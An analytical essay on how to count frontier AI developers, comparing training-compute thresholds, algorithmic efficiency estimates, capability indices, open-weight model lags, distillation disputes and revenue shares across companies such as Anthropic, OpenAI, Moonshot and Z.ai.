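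Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he thinks has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. He also considers total training compute a much worse guide to a model's ability than pretraining loss. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he suggested that a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its research.

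Anthropic did not give a figure for any model or explain how it counted. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification from McCandlish that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. It is still unclear whether they include synthetic data, or the training of a larger model from which Anthropic distilled a smaller one. "Most" could also exclude the models that are most important here. If Anthropic released a dozen models in 2026, five of them could have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

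Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, argued in a reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that the models below that threshold probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8.

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic pretrained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and he now thinks the figure was about a quarter of that. His inputs changed as follows:

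| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |

Multiplying six by the parameters and the tokens gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP for the first column and 7.3 × 10^25 for the second. The hardware figures are consistent with this fourfold difference, since half as many chips doing arithmetic at half the speed perform a quarter of the operations. Nesov had based the earlier guess partly on what Anthropic charges and earns for serving its models. A smaller model should be cheaper to serve, so he had to assume that the chips also run less efficiently when answering customers to keep the profit margins realistic. His method was careful, but the estimate was never very firm, since one sentence from the company could change it by a factor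 of four.

Nesov made a similar cut to his forecast for Anthropic's next large model, from 6 × 10^27 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^27. That would still be three times the compute used to train Grok 4, so he evidently does not expect large runs to stop mattering.

The disclosure also weakens an entry in the public count. Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4 rests on the assumption that a larger, later model must have used more compute. McCandlish's statement covers only 2026, so it does not refute that figure, but it makes the assumption look doubtful. Without Claude Opus 4, every model publicly estimated to be above 10^26 would be xAI's, and Anthropic's total on the list of known large runs would fall by about half. The disclosure also partly explains why so few models have public estimates above 10^26, when forecasters expected 24 to 30 by the end of 2026. Secrecy is one reason, but at least one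 leading developer was also training fewer models of that size than people assumed.

Some readers thought mainly about what this means for international agreements. backslashN called it "really bad news" for plans that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, and another commenter added that secret projects would be easier than the authors of one such plan had assumed. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods developed since then are three times as efficient, a model of the same ability would still need 10^26. (Anthropic itself has argued since June 2026 for a lower legal threshold, so the disclosure helps its case.)

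### How fast does algorithmic efficiency rise?

In the formula above, better methods appear as a higher b. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes k from the Llama models, calculates b for each frontier model whose compute is known, and finds that b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much training compute to get the same improvement from compute alone. A given level of capability therefore needs about a sixth as much training compute as it did a year earlier.

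At that rate, a developer in September 2026 could have matched Grok-3 with about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 4.6 × 10^26. A compute threshold that only one developer had clearly passed in early 2025 would then have excluded an equally capable model nineteen months later.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because k is. Each Llama generation has only four models, and the estimated efficiency gain is four times a year for the second generation but twenty for Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 estimate is higher because compute seems to improve those models less, so better methods have to account for more of the progress. The paper treats this result with some suspicion but found no good reason to drop it. The paper's full range for the gain is from 1, which would mean no gain, to 50.

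Small experiments give a much lower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, combining public methods and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, which is slightly less than doubling each year. Sixfold annual gains would have made it more than 40,000 times as efficient.

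Part of the difference is that Patel and Han tested only pretraining and only methods that developers had published. Scale may explain another part. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a standard one at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. If real methods behave like this, developers with large runs gain the most from them. Rising efficiency would then make a fixed threshold go out of date without doing much to help small developers catch up.

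The historical estimates also support a weaker claim than Kaplan's. They imply that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 a year at constant compute, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The frontier rose by 0.55 a year, so methods contributed roughly half of the gain and compute the rest. Kaplan may well be right that algorithms now contribute most of the gain, since he can see what Anthropic's models used, but the public data end in 2025 and don't show it.

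### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The efficiency estimate combines several kinds of progress, and one of them is reinforcement learning. Kaplan separates it out by comparing pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning doesn't affect, with scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. His figures for OpenAI's models, as 机器之心 reports them, are:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
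|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, and so the best pretraining, but o3 scored 12 points higher. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 is even larger, although their losses are almost the same. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that each company measures loss on its own data, so the Claude losses can't be compared with OpenAI's. Comparisons within one company don't have this problem.

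These figures do not include compute, and reinforcement learning uses a lot of it. They still suggest that two runs with the same total compute can produce very different models, depending on how the developer divides it between stages. Reinforcement learning also makes the total harder to interpret, because the model writes its attempts one token at a time, which keeps chips waiting for data. According to a calculation in one reply to *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a large model might use 12 percent of its chips' top speed in this phase, compared with about 40 percent in pretraining. At those rates, a FLOP of reinforcement learning takes more than three times as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining, so a FLOP count understates what such a model cost to make.

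A model's ability also depends on how much compute it uses while answering. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which developers began releasing in 2024, do better on hard problems when they can write more before replying. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before. It dates the speedup to around April 2024 and notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

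*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes between models that benefit from extra reasoning only up to the amount they used per task in training and newer models that keep improving well beyond it. For the newer models, a given amount of training compute doesn't correspond to a single level of capability, because the score depends on how much the user is willing to spend. A developer with spare chips for long answers can also get better results from the same model. This favours companies with a lot of inference capacity, which a count of training runs doesn't measure.

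### Does total R&D compute predict more?

Kaplan dismisses training compute as a measure of capability but, in the same article, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two views are compatible because a final training run is now a small part of what a leading developer spends on compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent of the chips' top speed, which would cost around $140 million at Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid per hour in 2024. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, about 70 times as much. Most of the rest goes to serving customers and to experiments that make the next model more efficient.

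Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that those experiments account for much of the company's recent progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI doing research work caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli's objection is that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips to test their ideas, and that once we allow for this, AI's share falls below half. One version of the argument uses this formula, which comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

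software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

With labour unchanged, four times the R&D compute would speed up progress by a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. You finds that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, so the effect could be large if R&D compute has kept pace. Tadepalli maintains that the conclusion does not depend on this formula. It still assumes that experiments are a real constraint on research, which seems plausible but is hard to confirm from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

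Meta's results show that having a similar amount of compute is not enough to produce a similarly capable model. At the end of 2025, its AI laboratory had about five-sixths as much compute as Anthropic. Meta's best model on Epoch AI's index, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 132.7, while Anthropic's best scored 149.9. The compute figures cover all uses, however, and Meta may have used less of its compute for research or added much of it too late in the year to help.

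To test R&D compute as a predictor of capability, researchers would need each developer's R&D compute by quarter, the size of its final runs by stage, and its models' scores with a fixed allowance for reasoning. They could then compare how well R&D compute and final-run size predict the rise in a developer's best score over the following year. Because there are so few frontier developers, this would require several years of new data or the disclosure of past figures. Some of this data may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Davidson asks companies to publish data on algorithmic progress, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs.

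### Counting developers by capability

If the aim is to count developers whose models are among the best, the direct approach is to measure the models. These are the best scores by developer on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 4.1 |
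| xAI | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | 8.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.0 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 144.7 | 9.3 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Medium 3 | 134.9 | 19.1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 132.7 | 21.3 |

The top score had risen by about a point a month over the previous year, so each point behind the leader corresponds very roughly to one month. Three developers were within five points of the leader and seven were within ten. Any cutoff between 10 and 19 points gives the same seven.

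This list is more believable than the one based on 10^25 FLOP. It includes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which the compute list omits, and leaves out Saudi Aramco and Inflection. It also puts Meta well behind, although Meta is one of only five developers on the compute list with a model above 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The index does not use compute, so researchers can use it to test the link between compute and capability, as long as they exclude compute figures inferred from benchmark scores.

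The index omits Z.ai, although its models are not far behind on cybersecurity. The order within the group of seven is also uncertain, since Qwen3-Max's interval runs from 139.5 to 152.5. A single score also hides specialisation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predict and worse on one that uses images. For a particular danger, such as help with cyberattacks, a test of that skill would be a better basis for counting.

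Tests also become less informative as models improve. About 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Developers also have a commercial reason to train for the tests the public watches.

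An index of released models can be months out of date, because companies may not yet have released their best models. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the index, nearly seven points above its best released model, Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Anthropic tested its own models in their best configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, and it uses many internal benchmarks, so these scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. OpenAI also has an unreleased model, for which Anthropic had no score.

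## Can a developer with little compute build a leading model?

A count of past training runs shows who has built large models, but not who could build one. Reaching a new level of ability some months after another developer is far cheaper than reaching it first. For example, Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 it released GLM-5.2, which CAISI considers probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) of its time. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier.

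### The cost of getting there first

Vladimir Nesov argued in June 2025, in *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, that only five companies both had enough compute for frontier training and were trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. They were Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. He expected compute to keep out almost any newcomer without an impressive record in AI, because of what a frontier training system costs to build:

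| Year | Training system | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $5–7 billion |
| 2025 | 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips | $7–11 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 chips of the GB200 type | $35–45 billion |

A developer with enough money still cannot get a system quickly. The 2026 version draws a gigawatt of power and needs liquid cooling, so the owner must construct new buildings, which takes at least nine months, and then spend another two or three months installing the chips. When a reader asked Nesov about SSI, a start-up that had recently raised $2 billion, he replied that even a breakthrough might not be enough, because ideas leak or competitors rediscover them, and the competitors would already have the chips to use them.

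The kind of chip matters too, because reinforcement learning is slow for a large model unless the model fits on a group of chips wired together tightly enough to act as one. Nesov thought that in 2025 only Google and OpenAI clearly had enough compute in this form.

His claim about compute has held up well. By his conversion, the 2026 system equals about a million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that four of the five companies had at least that much compute by the end of 2025, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, passed that level by mid-2026. However, these totals cover several sites and include chips that serve customers. All Chinese companies together owned about the same amount, so probably no single Chinese laboratory had a million. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent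 to China.

The list of five has been a worse guide to who builds the best models. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up that is not on the list, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. A company evidently did not need to be on Nesov's list to come close to the leaders. This doesn't refute Nesov, whose claim was about compute.

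The final training run is not the main expense. Hundreds of companies could afford the roughly $140 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but they lack the experience from thousands of earlier experiments and the people who ran them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the biggest spenders attract top researchers, often find new methods first and increasingly keep them secret. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

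### How followers save money

Secrecy doesn't fully stop followers from learning from leaders, however. Denain and Wu write that a follower can skip experiments by reading papers, listening to rumours, studying how a rival's model behaves, or learning that something is possible and concentrating on that. If this saves a lot, followers should be able to put a larger share of their R&D compute into final training runs. MiniMax seems to put in a larger share than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and evidence from three companies is inconclusive.

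Followers don't need to build data centres either. MiniMax rents all its R&D compute, and Z.ai apparently rents most of its own. Renting replaces a large upfront investment with monthly payments, but it requires somebody else to have built a data centre and be willing to rent to them.

The most disputed shortcut is distillation, which gives a developer some of the benefit of a stronger model's training without paying for that training. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. In a joint advisory published in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, allege that six Chinese developers have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, that this is the core of their strategy, and that it makes their development significantly faster and cheaper. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption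 bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of one such campaign but offered no hard evidence.

Moonshot says that the gains in Kimi K3, its July model, came from its own architecture. 佘 (2026) adds in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even though American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation in the meantime. This is good evidence that Chinese models' capabilities do not come entirely from distillation, but weaker evidence that distillation contributed little, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, and a developer can keep using data it collected earlier. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot attributes the new gains to much more reinforcement learning, which requires chips. The defences described in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in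 November, may provide a better test. If distillation accounts for much of the catching up, followers should fall further behind as such defences improve.

### How long should a compute gap last?

Rising algorithmic efficiency helps even a follower that copies nobody. Suppose a follower has 1/*s* of the compute that a leader used for some model, and efficiency rises *g*-fold a year. The follower can match that model after

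*t* = ln *s* / ln *g* years.

At the sixfold annual rate estimated from frontier models, a tenfold shortfall closes in ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. The table also shows the rate of about 1.9-fold a year from Patel and Han's small experiments and the twentyfold rate implied by the Llama 3.1 models.

| Compute shortfall | 1.9-fold a year | Sixfold a year | Twentyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
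| 3 times | 21 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 43 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| 100 times | 86 months | 31 months | 18 months |

Developers with less compute have caught up faster than they would if the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about level with Grok 4's 147.4, although Grok 4 had used some 86 times as much compute. At the sixfold rate, closing that gap should have taken 30 months, but it took less than seven. GPT-5 scored 150.0 with perhaps 11 times Kimi's compute, a gap that should have taken 16 months to close, and Kimi came within two points of it in under six months.

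Both of the larger compute figures are speculative, and Grok 4 was probably an inefficient model, which makes the shortfall look bigger than it was. The formula also assumes that the follower's methods are as good as the leader's were, plus the average improvement since then. A follower that has unusually good methods, or that distils another model, will do better than the formula predicts. DeepSeek and Z.ai, like Moonshot, have built strong models with little compute. In December 2025, both released models that used less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP and scored within ten points of the best.

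### Measured lags

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high to the day the developer released the open model's weights. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, and counting to that day would make the lag about 52 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on December 3. Amazon owns far more compute than Moonshot can plausibly use, so its longer lag suggests that something other than a shortage of chips held it back, unless it gave Ergo only a small part of its compute.

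The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. It scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171.

These two results concern different models, since Epoch AI published its comparison before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights. The new weights may not shorten the cybersecurity lag by much because, according to Maier, Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was already weak in this area. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, but *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 percent in a joint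 British and American government assessment, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models.

How far behind a follower appears also depends on when the gap is measured. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw some of the largest jumps in AI cyber ability it has ever recorded, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. After a jump like that, a follower will look further behind until it makes one of its own.

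Results can depend as much on the test as on the model. Several sources measure GLM-5.2, including AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the web page *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis's general index.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, general | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
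| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, general | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than it was overall, although the headline figures suggest the reverse. AISI found a longer lag on attacks with many steps than on short tasks, but it considers the evidence from the longer attacks weaker because it had fewer of them.

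Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models take to pass a given score after a closed model first does. The lag is four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten months where they are private, probably because developers train on tasks resembling the public questions, or on the questions themselves. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because testers often run open models through outside hosts that can degrade their performance, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the private tests.

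It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. The 17-benchmark analysis finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap was largest in December 2024, at nearly ten months, and has shrunk since. In *Prediction*, Dborin forecast from the narrowing gap that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

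No single figure deserves much weight, but nearly all of them lie between two and ten months. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, three months of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.6, and six and a half months by a factor of 2.6. The actual gaps in compute are much larger. OpenAI, for example, spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on R&D compute. Followers must therefore be gaining from more than the general rise in efficiency, and the obvious candidate is copying, in the broad sense that includes reading papers.

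### Why efficiency also helps the leaders

If efficiency closes a tenfold gap in 15 months, one might expect small developers to overtake large ones eventually. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why they usually don't. In their model, a developer's investment *i* buys a certain amount of compute, and that compute produces a certain performance *p*:

*p* = *f*(*i*)

The function *f* rises over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Reaching a given level of performance then costs less, so more developers can do it, which the paper calls the access effect. But a given investment also buys more performance, and this performance effect benefits the largest investors too.

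GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the start-up Mosaic said it could get the same performance for a tenth of that, but by then OpenAI was working on GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million.

By the same logic, the lag is constant when the leader's and follower's effective compute grow at the same rate. Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, both multiply their training compute by five each year, and both get the same sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. Effective compute then grows thirtyfold a year, and the follower reaches every level ln 10 / ln 30 = 0.68 years, or eight months, after the leader. If the follower can only triple its compute each year, the leader has nearly seventeen times as much after one year, and the lag grows to ten months. Pilz and colleagues think the gap has usually widened in this way, because the largest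 investors have raised their spending faster than everyone else.

By this argument, a small group stays ahead as long as extra performance remains valuable. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says this is happening in practice, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and open models are always catching up. Its post *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also predicts that closed laboratories will gain an advantage from training directly on feedback from their users, which followers can't copy from a published paper.

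The argument fails where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a hundred times the compute would now improve them almost not at all. Steeply diminishing returns have a similar effect even without a ceiling. A leader can also lose its advantage if it releases its model's weights or someone steals them, since anyone with the weights can use the model without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues note that even then, an early leader may keep its customers through habit and integration with other products.

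A performance ceiling on one task does not help followers with the next. But if a capability becomes dangerous at a fixed level, the access effect is what matters, because others can still reach that level even if the same group of leaders always stays ahead.

### A graded count

Three developers lead now: Anthropic, OpenAI and, less certainly, Google DeepMind. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's index with 169 points, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, but in early September the company's newest model had scored only 157, so a count made then could reasonably have included only two developers.

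About eight developers are within a year of the leaders. Six of them have recent models with a measured lag. The tests used to measure it differ, so the table does not rank them.

| Developer | Model, 2026 | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark, April | 2 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | 2 months |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, April | 2 to 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max preview, April | 5 to 8 months |
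| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, June | 3 to 7 months |
| Amazon | Ergo, December | 6 months |

A company with a great deal of compute can be far behind and recover quickly, as Meta did. At the end of 2025, its best model was 21 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index. Four months later, its Muse Spark model was within three points of the leader.

Xiaomi probably belongs here too. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) names Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro among the models that K3.1 Pro overtook. The case for including SpaceXAI rests mostly on its chips and on Grok 4, which was near the frontier in July 2025. MiniMax is a plausible ninth developer.

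**Perhaps five others could enter with corporate or state money.** This number is the least certain, because nobody can test it in advance. Microsoft and Nvidia have money, chips and some experience of training models. ByteDance has trained above 10^25 FLOP and may already belong in the group above. Huawei designs its own chips and has trained a large model, but Nesov gave it only a tiny chance of supplying a frontier system for 2026, because China could not make enough advanced chips and memory. Saudi Arabia could pay for a system, and Aramco's Metabrain is evidence of some interest, but money would not give it experienced researchers. Any of the five would need at least a year to build a system at the leaders' scale. Matching last year's best model would take much less, as Z.ai did it on rented chips.

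## When do revenue and user shares tell more than compute shares?

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI and less than half as much revenue. Seven months later, its revenue was reportedly about 60 percent higher than OpenAI's. Compute shares did not indicate this reversal, which matters for judging which companies can raise prices, which ones businesses rely on, and which can pay for the next models.

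### What sales figures reveal

Prices are the most direct evidence of market power. Vercel runs a gateway through which developers send requests to many companies' models. In August 2026, Anthropic received 65 percent of spending on the gateway and handled 30 percent of the tokens, according to The State of AI. It therefore earned about 4.3 times as much per token as the other developers did on average. Some of that difference may exist because people buy Anthropic's larger models for harder work. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's pricing power was limited, with price cuts and discounts reducing its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3 percent of what it would otherwise have earned, assuming the lower prices attracted no extra use.

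Sales records also show how much a company depends on its customers. No single customer provided more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although the five largest together provided about a quarter, according to Sacra. Customers from a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold, but they could still leave. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, as Fortune (2026) reports.

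Revenue also pays for later models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute produces better AI. When Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* compared the costs of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, each was spending two to three times its revenue, so investors were covering most of the costs. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating expenses exceeded its revenue by only 3 percent. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, more than eight times its revenue for the quarter. Revenue alone understates what a developer can spend, particularly if it has eager investors or a rich parent company.

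### What counts as a market?

Competition authorities define a market by what buyers can substitute. They commonly use the hypothetical monopolist test, in which they imagine that one firm controls every product in a proposed market and ask whether it could profitably raise prices by a small amount, often 5 percent. If too many buyers would switch to something else, the proposed market is too narrow, and the authorities add the products those buyers would choose.

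The imaginary monopolist breaks even when the fraction of sales it loses is

*x* / (*x* + *m*)

where *x* is the price rise and *m* is the margin on each sale before fixed costs, both as fractions of the original price. Suppose closed models earn a margin of 45 percent. A 5 percent price rise then pays off only if the monopolist loses less than 10 percent of its sales. If more buyers than that would switch to open-weight models, the two kinds of model belong in the same market.

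The public evidence on switching is mixed. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, says in Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic dominate business spending in the United States. According to data from the payments company Ramp, cited in Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), 6.1 percent of businesses that spend money on AI paid for a platform that serves open-source and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January. If so few buyers switch despite such a large price gap, many probably don't regard the cheaper models as substitutes, at least for their harder work. Habit and security concerns may also hold them back.

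Similar quality isn't enough to show that two models compete in the same market. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes the leading models of November 2024 as close substitutes because users comparing answers would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55 percent of the time. That comparison left out price and the cost of moving a company's software from one model to the other.

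A developer carries out a final training run for itself, with no buyer, no price and nothing to substitute, so "frontier training" isn't a market in this sense. The developer does take part in markets when it buys chips, rents data centres, hires researchers and sells access to the finished model. The economist Joshua Gans, in *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, distinguishes three more specific markets, for the data used to train models, for the data a model receives when it makes a prediction, and for the predictions themselves. Shares of training compute describe how developers have divided up a resource, but they can't establish that any developer has power over customers.

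### The same firms by compute and by revenue

The table compares Epoch AI's compute estimates for December 2025 with annualised revenue at about the same date. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Developer | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Annualised revenue | Source for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | about $21 billion | You and Bye |
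| Anthropic | 1.19 million | $9 billion | You and Bye |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | none from Llama | Korinek and Vipra |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | under $1 billion | You and Bye |
| China's six leading AI firms | under 1 million, if they used only Chinese-owned chips | about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined (October 2026) | Epoch AI |

OpenAI's revenue is $21 billion, which is the two companies' combined $30 billion minus Anthropic's $9 billion. Google DeepMind is missing because its own revenue is hard to separate, since Google sells its models partly through a cloud business that also rents out chips.

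OpenAI earned about $12,000 a year for each H100-equivalent it used, Anthropic about $7,600, and SpaceXAI at most $1,600. Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it makes its money from advertising, which also pays for its chips. A ranking by AI sales would put Meta near the bottom, although few companies can spend as much on a new model.

SpaceXAI's sales are difficult to isolate. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) combines the accounts of xAI and the social network X, which together had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, according to Social Media Today. Most of that probably came from X. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculates that the AI segment without X's advertising provided 6.7 percent of SpaceX's revenue, or about $1.25 billion, and this presumably still includes subscriptions to X. The Anthropic deal makes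 future figures even harder to interpret. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports revenue of $818 million for the unit in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month comes to more than four times that each quarter. Counting the rent as AI revenue would greatly overstate how much SpaceXAI earns from selling its models.

For Anthropic and OpenAI, sales growth in early 2026 was a better guide to their later compute than their compute shares at the time. Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in 2025, compared with nearly fourfold for OpenAI. By the end of July 2026 Anthropic had reportedly reached an annualised $65 billion, while OpenAI was at just over $40 billion in August. Some of this gap may come from accounting, because when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and OpenAI records only its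 cut. To explain the whole gap, this difference would have to inflate Anthropic's figure by about 60 percent, which seems too much. Anthropic's compute bill has since been catching up with OpenAI's.

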